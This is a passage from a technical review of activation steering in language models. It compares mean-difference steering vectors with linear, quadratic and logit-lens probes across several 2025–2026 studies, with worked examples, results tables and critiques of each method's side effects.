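Steering with the mean difference has no side effect in the first row, and steering with the probe has none in the last. In the middle row, both change the second feature, but in opposite directions. The mean difference raises that feature because it is higher in the positive class, while the probe lowers it because the probe still uses it to cancel noise. We can't tell from the concept's name which case applies. A later section covers experiments that compare the two kinds of direction in real networks.

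Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, examined what mean differences contain. One of their vectors was the average representation of answers to biomedical questions minus that of answers to general instructions. For each token's representation in the biomedical answers, they found the most similar one in the general answers and subtracted it. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference from positive multiples of about four out of 16 directions.

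To find out what the directions meant, they steered a language model with each one and had another model describe the effect. They kept the directions that were relevant to the dataset, had a reliable effect and didn't duplicate each other. This left two to seven directions in each setting. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the biomedical vector yielded four directions, which made the model talk about cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

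Hiramatsu and colleagues then steered answers to 128 general instructions and asked a model to name the most prominent new idea in each answer. If a vector has one meaning, these names should be similar. At the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B, their average similarity was 0.21 for the mean difference and 0.33 for the four directions. The directions had the higher average in seven of the eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. In the eighth, the mean difference also had a narrow meaning, cyberattacks.

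Some components of a mean difference can have opposing effects. The vector from safe to unsafe answers included directions for harmful topics and directions that made the model describe a request as illegal or decline it. Removing one of the second kind noticeably changed the model's behaviour at the earlier of the two layers tested.

These results make it quite likely that the vectors were composite, but they don't give a definitive list of the parts. Language models made all the judgments, and Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to check them against. They also applied their filtering to randomly chosen differences and found that the filtering itself accounts for some of the gain in consistency.

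The parts depend on the method used to find them. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, the consistency scores were comparable but the meanings changed. At one layer of Llama 3.1-8B, the autoencoder gave four directions for the safety data, including one for hacking and one for emotional manipulation. Singular value decomposition gave a single direction, which made the model use the word "online". We would expect this if many sets of directions can rebuild the same differences.

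### When the best probe is curved

The formula Σ⁻¹Δμ assumes that both classes have the same covariance matrix. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, work out what happens if they don't. For two normal distributions with means μ₊ and μ₋ and covariances Σ₊ and Σ₋, the log-odds of the positive class are

−½ λᵀ(Σ₊⁻¹ − Σ₋⁻¹)λ + (Σ₊⁻¹μ₊ − Σ₋⁻¹μ₋)·λ + constant

The first term is quadratic and vanishes if the covariances are equal, which leaves the weights Σ⁻¹Δμ. If the shared covariance is the identity matrix, the weights are the mean difference Δμ.

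Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and averages of 0.5 and −0.5 in the two classes. The second, independent coordinate averages zero in both, but its variance is 1 in the positive class and 4 in the negative class. Extreme values of the second coordinate, whether high or low, are then evidence for the negative class. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds are

λ₁ + 0.69 − 0.375λ₂²

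A linear weight on λ₂ can't express this, because any nonzero weight would treat high and low values differently. The best linear probe gives λ₂ no weight, so the points (1, 0) and (1, 3) get the same score, even though their true probabilities of being in the positive class are 0.84 and 0.16. No linear probe can satisfy the invariance assumption for these labels.

To steer with a quadratic probe, Zhu and Khalili add a multiple of its gradient, which depends on where the representation is. In the example, the gradient is (1, −0.75λ₂). At (1, 3) it is (1, −2.25), so steering moves the second coordinate more than twice as far as the first. Steering along the mean difference would not change the second coordinate. A quadratic probe can thus be more accurate than any linear one and still add another kind of unrelated feature to the steering direction, one whose spread differs between the classes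 although its average doesn't. Like linear weights, the gradient is also a filter that cancels noise.

In practice, Zhu and Khalili got better results on TruthfulQA with a quadratic probe than with the mean difference or a linear probe. A full quadratic term for 4,096 coordinates has more than 16 million entries, so they used a restricted form, which brings the whole probe to about 12,000 parameters. They scored each method by multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. For Llama-2-7B, the quadratic probe scored 20.4%, the mean difference 18.8% and the linear probe 13.3%. For Gemma-3-12B, the scores were 20.7%, 16.4% and 16.0%.

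The quadratic probe did better because its direction changed from input to input. Zhu and Khalili tested this by averaging the probe's gradient over the training examples and steering every input with that one vector. The result for Llama-2-7B fell to 13.5%, about the same as for the linear probe, so the gain did not come from a better average direction.

Better classification doesn't explain the advantage of quadratic steering either, at least for refusal, where the probes were compared directly. The restricted quadratic probe was less accurate than the linear one (88.9% against 92.9%), yet steering with it made Llama-2-7B slightly more resistant to three kinds of attack. On TruthfulQA, the larger gain from quadratic steering may have come with worse next-token prediction. Llama-2-7B's loss on held-out text was 2.41 after quadratic steering and 2.13 after linear steering, although the two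 losses were almost equal for Gemma-3-12B.

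## Measured violations and side effects, at the output and inside the network

Park and colleagues steered representations at the output layer, where the softmax formula gives the true concept probability, and recorded how much the concept and everything else changed as they steered. They also tested the invariance assumption directly by comparing the steered representations with those of real texts.

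### Models, concepts and texts

They steered their language model, Gemma-3-4B, from the base form of a verb to the third person ("maintain" to "maintains"), the "-ing" form or the past tense, and from English words to French ones. The representations came from C4, a large collection of web text.

Texts were selected only if the model gave one side of the pairs a probability of at least 0.7, which excludes every text on which the model is undecided. If the base members together have a probability of at least 0.7, the target members have at most 0.3, so the concept probability is at most 0.3/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.3. If the target members have at least 0.7, the concept probability is also at least 0.7. Steering towards a concept probability of 1 takes the representation through the range between 0.3 and 0.7, where the probes had no training examples.

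The texts were ordinary sentences rather than matched pairs, so the two groups could also differ in sentence structure and in which verbs the model predicted.

The other model was MetaCLIP-2, a version of CLIP, so λ is the representation of a caption and pictures take the place of tokens. Some pictures were computer-generated arrangements of coloured shapes, and others were photographs from the standard COCO collection. The concepts included blue to red, yellow to green, dog to cat and carrot to broccoli.

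A picture of a dog and a bicycle forms a counterfactual pair with a picture of a cat and a bicycle. A picture of a dog and a cat has no counterpart, so ideal steering from dog to cat would leave that picture's probability unchanged.

### Two directions to steer along

Park and colleagues computed two directions for each concept. The *primal mean difference* is the ordinary mean difference of λ, and the *dual mean difference* is the mean difference of the dual coordinates φ(λ). They used each direction as a probe and tried both Euclidean and dual steering along it.

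The primal mean difference is a displacement between representations, so it can be added to λ without a type mismatch. The dual mean difference is a difference between averages of output vectors, so it has the type of a probe. Dual steering therefore adds it to φ(λ).

If the next word is almost certainly a target member, φ(λ) is close to the average output vector of the target members. The dual mean difference therefore resembles the gradient of the concept's log-odds, E[γ | W = 1, λ] − E[γ | W = 0, λ], except that its two averages come from different texts. If the model assigns most of the probability to "is" or "has" after the target texts and to "make" or "get" after the base texts, the dual mean difference includes the difference between these verbs as well as the difference in grammatical form.

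### Measuring off-target change in three ways

The first measure is the total probability of all the pairs. Ideal steering moves probability only within pairs, so this total should stay constant. If it falls, probability has moved to tokens outside the pairs.

The second measure is the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering. It also detects shifts in probability from one pair to another, for example from "maintain" and "maintains" to "operate" and "operates". Park and colleagues added a small offset to the probabilities to keep the divergence stable when a probability approached zero.

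The third measure compares rankings. For each item z in the off-target distribution, it multiplies the original probability by the change in the item's inverse rank, then adds up the results:

Σ P^Z(z) · |1/(rank after steering) − 1/(rank before steering)|

An output with a probability of 0.60 that falls from first place to second contributes 0.60 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.30 to the measure. An output with a probability of 0.01 that falls from 10th place to 20th contributes 0.0005. The measure therefore mostly reflects changes among the most likely outputs.

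Park and colleagues plotted all three against the concept probability, so they compared methods that had changed the concept equally. This is fairer than comparing them at equal strengths or equal probe scores, because a method can seem to have fewer side effects at a given score only because it changed the concept less.

### Good probes that violate the assumption

When Park and colleagues projected the test representations onto either mean difference, the base examples separated well from the target examples, so both directions were good probes by the usual standard.

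They then plotted the concept's log-odds against the probe score for the steered representations and the test examples. Representations on dual steering paths typically had lower log-odds than test examples with the same score. This violates the invariance assumption, which implies that representations with equal scores have equal log-odds.

A mean difference doesn't determine a probe's scale or offset, but a wrong choice of either can't explain the gap. Changing them only recalibrates the scores, and recalibration can't close a gap between representations with equal scores. The selection of texts can't account for the gap either. Leaving out undecided texts may change the gap's apparent size, but if the assumption held, any two representations with the same score would have the same log-odds, however the researchers had chosen them.

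Park and colleagues conclude that the assumption is "not strictly satisfied in practice". They don't give an average size for the gap, though its size matters a good deal for steering. A shortfall of 0.2 in the log-odds lowers a concept probability of 0.90 to 0.88, while a shortfall of 3 lowers it to 0.31.

The minimisation behind dual steering probably explains the direction of the gap, but Park and colleagues don't test this inference. In the five-token model with the mixed direction, dual steering kept the change in the output small by getting part of the score from another feature. Real texts aren't selected to keep that change small. The plots also include Euclidean paths, but Park and colleagues describe the shortfall only for the dual ones, which fits this explanation.

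If a probe includes even a modest amount of another feature, steering with it can change that feature more than the concept. Suppose the concept's log-odds depend only on the first coordinate of λ, but the probe has the direction (1, 0.5). Let the covariance matrix of the output vectors be diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.1, so that moving along the second coordinate changes the output much less. A small dual step then has the direction (1/1, 0.5/0.1) = (1, 5). It raises the probe's score by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 for every unit of change in the concept, so the concept accounts for only 29% of the increase. With a Euclidean step, which has the direction (1, 0.5), the concept accounts for 80%.

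### Dual steering still did better

Both methods raised the concept probability to nearly 1. Dual steering along the dual mean difference caused less off-target change than the other method on all three measures for the English-to-French, yellow-to-green, and carrot-to-broccoli concepts. Park and colleagues report the same overall pattern for their other concepts and for the primal mean difference.

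One test text breaks off after "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", where the model's likely next words are verbs such as "maintain" and "operate". Dual steering moved probability from these verbs directly to "maintains" and "operates". Euclidean steering also raised the concept probability, but partway through it gave substantial probability to the unrelated word "to".

With the caption "a photo of one cat", Euclidean steering towards dogs made the picture with both a cat and a dog the most probable one for part of the path. A straight line in λ favours outputs that suit both ends, which probably also explains the black-and-white dog halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog".

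The theorem about dual steering does not predict this advantage, because it compares representations with equal probe scores, while the experiments compare representations with equal concept probabilities. The two comparisons can disagree when the probe is imperfect. In the example with the direction (1, 0.5), a small dual step moves the second coordinate ten times as far as a Euclidean step that changes the concept equally, so the dual step's off-target KL divergence is about 100 times as large. The advantage of dual steering in the experiments is therefore a finding about these models and directions, and a more contaminated probe could reverse it.

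For several concepts, Euclidean steering along the primal mean difference also kept the total probability of the pairs nearly constant and the KL divergence low. Park and colleagues would expect this when β·γ_y is larger for every pair member than for every other token. Adding tβ to λ then multiplies the softmax numerators of the pair members by more than those of the other tokens, so the total probability of the pairs can't fall. In the language-model tests, this total started at 0.7 or more, so it had little room to rise. The ranking of off-target items could still shift considerably.

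These successes can occur even if the invariance assumption is false. The assumption does not constrain tokens outside the pairs, and whether Euclidean steering leaks probability depends largely on how it affects those tokens. The dual steering algorithm stopped based on the concept probability, not the score, so it kept going if the concept probability lagged behind the score. Truthfulness has no such pairs, so someone steering towards it would have only the score to go by and could stop too early without knowing it.

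### Carrying the geometry back to earlier layers

FishBack, the method that Wang and colleagues propose for intermediate layers, chooses a displacement of the representation h by its effect on the output. Let λ = f(h) be the final representation that the remaining layers compute from h, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of f at h. A small displacement δh changes λ by about Jδh. If H is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, Cov[γ | λ], then

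KL divergence ≈ ½ (Jδh)ᵀH(Jδh) = ½ δhᵀGδh, where G = JᵀHJ

The matrix G, which Wang and colleagues call the *pullback Fisher metric*, measures a displacement by how far it moves the output distribution.

The probe itself stays at the output layer, where it is again a mean difference β. Its score changes by β·(Jδh), which equals q·δh with q = Jᵀβ. To raise the score by ρ with the smallest change in the output, we minimise ½ δhᵀGδh subject to q·δh = ρ. If G is invertible, the solution is

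δh = ρ G⁻¹q / (q·G⁻¹q)

In practice, G is nearly singular and needs the same kind of regularisation as dual steering. At the output layer, J is the identity matrix and the solution points along H⁻¹β, the direction of a small dual steering step.

For example, let G be diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, and let q = (1, 1). The optimal direction is (0.25, 4), which is mostly along the second coordinate because G's entry is smaller there. Raising the score by 1 in this direction produces a KL divergence of about 0.12 nats. Moving along q itself, as Euclidean steering would, produces 0.53 nats, or 4.5 times as much. If q were (1, 0), both methods would move in the same direction and FishBack would have no advantage.

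Wang and colleagues found that G is very far from a multiple of the identity. In GPT-2 Small, h has 768 coordinates, but the effective number of directions that affect the output ranged from about 18 at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11. In the larger Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was between 3 and 7 out of 4,096, according to an approximation that kept 50 directions. Displacements of the same length therefore have very different effects on the output, and most have almost none.

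The formula minimises the total change in the output. It also minimises off-target change only if the same two conditions as for dual steering hold: all pairs have the same odds, which Wang and colleagues call separability, and the concept probability depends only on the probe score. FishBack applies the geometry at earlier layers but still takes the probe as given. If β includes an unrelated feature, q includes it too, and FishBack raises the mixed score with the least change in the output.

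### How much FishBack reduced off-target change

Wang and colleagues tested the third-person, "-ing" and past-tense concepts on C4 texts selected by the same 0.7 rule. They steered each text to concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and compared the methods' off-target KL divergence at each probability.

They modified the formula's direction before applying it, because its component along q can be so small that reaching the target would take impractically large steps. They fixed this component at 0.5 of the step's length (0.3 for GPT-2 Small) and used the formula only for the part at right angles to q. The Euclidean version in their comparison used the same procedure without the part at right angles, so it moved along q alone.

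FishBack was also compared with five existing methods. CAA and ActAdd both add differences between the network's activity on contrasting inputs. CAA averages over many examples, while ActAdd, Turner and colleagues' method, uses one pair of prompts. ITI is Li and colleagues' method. ReFT and Representation Surgery fit their interventions to data. The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's, and the share of cases in which FishBack's was lower. It covers all four tested layers of GPT-2 Small, but only the early and middle layers of the larger models.

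| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Euclidean version | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best existing method in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

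The last row describes an oracle that picks, in hindsight, the best of the five existing methods for each case. FishBack still did better in about two thirds of cases. But the results vary widely. Against CAA on GPT-2 Small, the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.81 to 3.03, so CAA had less off-target change in at least a quarter of the cases.

Wang and colleagues also tested each combination of concept, layer and competing method separately. After correction for the number of tests, FishBack's advantage was significant in 58 of 68 combinations on GPT-2 Small. At the early and middle layers of the larger models, it was significant in 25 of 35 combinations on Llama-3-8B and 33 of 36 on Qwen3-8B.

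The divergence in these comparisons leaves out the pairs' tokens, so it covers only part of the off-target change. If m₀ and m are the total probabilities of the pairs before and after steering, the full off-target divergence is

d(m₀ ‖ m) + m₀ · D_pairs + (1 − m₀) · D_rest

The first term measures leakage between the pairs and the other tokens, D_pairs measures shifts from one pair to another, and D_rest is the quantity in the table. Wang and colleagues' defence is that the pairs have little of the probability, but this contradicts their selection rule, which requires the pairs to have at least 0.7. D_rest therefore has a weight of at most 0.3. If steering reduced the pairs' total from 0.8 to 0.4 and left the proportions among the other tokens unchanged, the leak would add 0.33 nats to the full divergence, while D_rest would be zero. The table shows that FishBack changes the relative probabilities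 of the unrelated tokens less, but it doesn't show how much probability leaks to them. That leakage was the most visible fault of Euclidean steering at the output layer.

Each comparison also includes only cases in which both methods reached the target. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, FishBack reached every target and ActAdd reached 13% of them, so the ratio for ActAdd comes only from that 13%.

On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of the targets, depending on the layer, while the Euclidean version reached 23% to 36%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Euclidean version's slow progress along the concept. This is puzzling, because small steps along q raise the probe score fastest. Either the steps were too large for the derivative to predict the change in score accurately, or the score rose without a matching rise in the concept probability, which would be another violation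 of the invariance assumption. Probe scores along the paths could distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report only concept probabilities.

### Where the advantage disappears

FishBack lost most of its advantage at layers about three quarters of the way through the larger models. It was significantly better in only 1 of 18 combinations at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. But on GPT-2 Small, it was significantly better in all 18 combinations at the deepest tested layer.

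Wang and colleagues explain this by the condition number κ of G, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. They prove that the side effect of moving along q is at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ) times that of the optimal displacement. In the example with entries 4 and 0.25, κ is 16 and the ratio reaches its limit of 4.5. Between the early and the deepest tested layers, κ fell by a factor of three in Llama-3-8B and forty in Qwen3-8B.

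A lower limit is at best part of the explanation. At layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, κ was about 3,900, which allows the costs to differ by a factor of almost 1,000. At layer 16, κ was about 4,000, yet FishBack was significantly better there in 10 of 18 combinations. The position of q relative to the eigenvectors of G must matter more. In line with this, at the deepest layers a measure of how far q lies along directions that strongly affect the output predicted the gain in individual cases, with rank correlations of 0.50 for Llama-3-8B and 0.62 for Qwen3-8B. At the early layers the correlations were close to zero. On GPT-2 Small the correlation at the deepest layer was negative, which Wang and colleagues leave unexplained.

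They also tried the output layer's matrix H at earlier layers, without the Jacobians. This is possible because h and λ have the same number of coordinates in these models, but the coordinates don't mean the same thing. At the early and middle layers of the larger models, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with q, so it was almost the same as the Euclidean direction. On GPT-2 Small, H did change the direction, but at three of the four layers, steering along the new direction caused more off-target change than Euclidean steering.

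Using H instead of G multiplied the off-target divergence by a median of 1.35 to 2.72 on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 on Qwen3-8B, depending on the layer. The evidence for Llama-3-8B is weak. Wang and colleagues' ratio at layer 8 is 0.98, slightly in favour of H, although they write that G did better in every comparison. The other two layers have only five cases each. Dual steering uses the correct geometry for the final representation, but these results give no reason to expect it to help at an earlier layer without the Jacobian.

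### Side effects on behaviour

Verb endings are a convenient test because they come in pairs. People more often want to steer traits such as caution or brevity, where the side effects are changes in other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each of 67 behaviours, they computed the mean difference in activations between prompts that express it and prompts that suppress it, then added this vector at a middle layer. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the intended behaviour. They steered with each of these at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They kept to strengths that didn't make the text degenerate.

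Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions. The number of side effects varied greatly between behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

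A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. It ranged from answers becoming terse to answers becoming more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative. Without steering, the strongest pattern in the same behaviours accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation, so steering creates most of this link between them. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the effects.

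People sometimes check for side effects by calculating the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. In tests by Ong and colleagues, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Steering with a vector that had low similarity to the refusal direction could still affect refusal.

One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects are not. When steering A affected B and steering B affected A, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

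Steering behaviour A can increase behaviour B even when steering B decreases A, because the probe for a behaviour can point in a different direction from the vector used to steer it. Let v_A and v_B be the steering vectors for the two behaviours, and let q_A and q_B be the gradients that give each behaviour's response to a small displacement. Steering A changes B by q_B·v_A, while steering B changes A by q_A·v_B. If v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), q_A = (1, −0.3) and q_B = (0.3, 1), the first effect is +0.3 and the second is −0.3, even though the cosine similarity between the steering vectors is zero.

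Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by using a steering vector for the steered behaviour and a linear probe for each behaviour that steering might affect. They learned from the models' unsteered text how a displacement at one layer carries over to one four or five layers later, where they fitted the probes. Each probe's response to the carried-over steering vector predicted the direction of the side effect. Among side effects that the method flagged as large, the predicted direction was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

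## Whether the best probe is also the best steering direction

In direct comparisons, the mean difference has usually steered better than the probe. Still, there is some evidence that detection and steering are linked, because a simple linear reading of a concept can predict whether steering will work at all. Many researchers use a single direction for both, which saves work if the direction that detects a concept best also steers it best. Ong and colleagues instead used one kind of vector to change a behaviour and another to detect the change.

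### Reading a concept through the model's own output matrix

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to predict which concepts can be steered, and at which layers. The prediction uses the *logit lens*, which treats an intermediate representation h as if it were the final one. We normalise h as the model would at the end, take its inner product with each token's output vector, and pick the token with the highest value. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the logit lens is right if that token is "France". The *linear accessibility* of a concept at a layer is the share of prompts for which the logit lens is right.

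Billa wrote 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and steered up to 24 of them in each model. The steering vector was the mean difference between prompts with one answer and prompts with the other, and Billa measured its effect as the rise in the target answer's probability. In five language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the continents had an accessibility of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20. For "dangerous" and "safe", both were practically zero.

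Concepts like the second one make the correlation look stronger because they have neither accessibility nor a steering effect. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was still between 0.84 and 0.93 in three models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. These figures come from 9 to 14 concepts per model.

Accessibility also predicted the best layer for steering. For five broader topics, including arithmetic and geography, accessibility was zero in the first 16 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at the middle layer did almost nothing. Steering at the layer with the highest accessibility, excluding the final layer, gave at least 99.6% of the largest effect at any layer. Some of this agreement arises because accessibility and the steering effect both increase with depth. With depth held constant, their correlation was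 0.51.

One exception was "even" and "odd", which had an accessibility of 0.27, but steering changed the target's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa applied the logit lens to the steering vector, "odd" ranked 13,440th, so the vector mainly promoted other words. Billa also names gender as an exception, with an accessibility of 0.50 and an effect of only 0.012, because "she" was already likely before steering. But in Billa's full list of results, gender has an effect of 0.151, one of the largest. "Plant" and "animal" are a clearer exception in that list, with an accessibility of 0.49 and an effect of 0.04.

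### Why accessibility differs from probe accuracy

A trained probe can use any direction that separates the examples, including one that the rest of the network ignores. Linear accessibility requires no training and uses the output vectors from which the model computes its answer, so it is high only if the concept is already in a form that the output can express.

Billa's logistic probes were over 93% accurate at every layer for all five topics, including the layers where steering did nothing. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. Billa used the probe only to choose the layer, and steered with the mean difference. Probe accuracy can therefore be a bad guide to where to steer, but these results don't show whether the probe's weights are a good steering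 direction.

Billa's explanation is that adding v to h changes the target's logit by about v·γ, where γ is the target's output vector. This approximation ignores the remaining layers, so it is most plausible near the output. Wang and colleagues similarly used the output layer's geometry at earlier layers, which usually increased the side effects.

Linear accessibility also requires a single-token answer. For refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa instead measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones, a measure much like probe accuracy. Across the eight layers where Billa tested steering, this separation had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. Detection accuracy can therefore predict the steering effect very well for one concept and hardly at all for another.

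### A family of directions between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, kept the layer fixed and varied the direction. They used the family

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, and λ is a positive number. As λ grows, Σ matters less and the direction approaches Δμ. If Σ is invertible, the direction approaches Σ⁻¹Δμ as λ shrinks. Under the normal model with equal covariances, this is the best linear classifier, a filter in the sense that Pahde and colleagues use.

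In the earlier example of a probe that cancels noise, Δμ is (1, 0), both features have a variance of 1 within each class, and their correlation is 0.9. The family then contains these directions:

| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.78 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0.76 |

Real representations have thousands of coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than coordinates, so their estimate of Σ had no inverse and λ had to be positive. They set λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, and tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ. They also tried Δμ itself.

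A direction can appear to steer better because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal side effects, measured as the KL divergence between the original and steered next-token distributions, averaged over 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They steered at six strengths and interpolated to find each direction's effect at the same divergence, which was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept. Directions matched on neutral text may still change the model's predictions on other text by different amounts.

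Sadeghi and Becker steered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little before the middle. For truthfulness, they used 5,882 true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions and measured how much steering increased the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They gave the model the beginning of a review, followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

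### The best probe was not the best steering direction

The best probes had λ between τ and 3τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But the strongest steering came from directions with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which are much closer to the mean difference. This was true for both concepts in all three models. In Gemma, steering along the mean difference for truthfulness worked even though its AUROC was 0.60, hardly better than guessing.

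How well the probe steered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe had 99% to 111% of the mean difference's effect, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference on new reviews.

Most of this pattern follows if we assume that only the part of a displacement along Δμ changes the behaviour. Directions at the probe end of the family had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and within the side-effect budget they could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the mean-difference displacement. A direction with a cosine of 0.25 and 1.4 times the length should therefore have 35% of the mean difference's effect. This calculation gave roughly the right position for the best steering direction in all six cases. It underestimated the probe's effect in Gemma,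 where the prediction for truthfulness was 33% and the measured effect was 64%.

In these tests, the texts used to find the direction differed from those used for steering. For instance, the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of a review, but steering began after 24 words and the added phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the comparison with matched texts. The table shows the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect.

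| Concept and model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

In all six cases, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, but the size of the penalty changed a lot. In Gemma, the direction at τ now steered truthfulness better than the mean difference did, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds. For sentiment, the probe-like direction became much weaker, and intermediate directions no longer had an advantage in LLaMA and Gemma.

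The sentiment figures for matched texts probably make the best probes look worse than they were, because the table shows the direction at τ. The best probe for these texts was at 3τ in Gemma, around 3τ to 10τ in Qwen and at 32τ in LLaMA, and all of these are closer to the mean difference than the direction at τ is.

Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the original comparison at ten layers in each model, with six directions. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although in four of these the ranges of near-optimal directions overlapped. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where steering with the mean difference had no effect on truthfulness.

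This is strong evidence that the two optima differ within this family, but it covers only two concepts and three models. The directions also come from a formula, and a logistic probe trained on few examples with many coordinates may point in a different direction. The truthfulness examples came from a single dataset. A larger gap between log-probabilities also does not necessarily change the model's answer. A third concept, which Sadeghi and Becker used to make models abstain, showed a less clear separation.

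### Carrying directions from one model to another

Sadeghi and Becker also tested the distinction between probes and displacements by transferring both between models. They used neutral text to fit a linear map M from model A's representations to model B's, and a second map N from B back to A. A displacement δ in A becomes Mδ in B. A probe w on A becomes Nᵀw on B, because this gives B's representations the same scores that w would give them after N maps them back to A.

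The choice of rule mattered most for Gemma. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred Gemma's mean differences to the other models as displacements, the vectors had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences, compared with −13% to 7% under the rule for probes. The type mismatch that Park and colleagues and Yao and colleagues describe can therefore determine whether a steering vector works.

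### Detection and steering for 500 concepts

*AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, covers far more concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used 500 of them, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they fitted the methods to 144 examples, half of which were responses that another language model had written to include the concept.

Wu and colleagues tested steering by having the models answer ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero. For each method and concept, they chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

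| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the mean difference detected the concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. Sparse autoencoder features give more direct evidence that better detection need not improve steering. When Wu and colleagues chose features by how well they detected the concept instead of by their descriptions, the average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

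One direction can still be good at both tasks. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the positive responses more likely. It detected concepts about as well as the ordinary probe, which gets no training signal from the effect of moving the representation, and had more than five times the probe's steering score. Even so, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with ReFT-r1.

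### What the mean difference is optimal for

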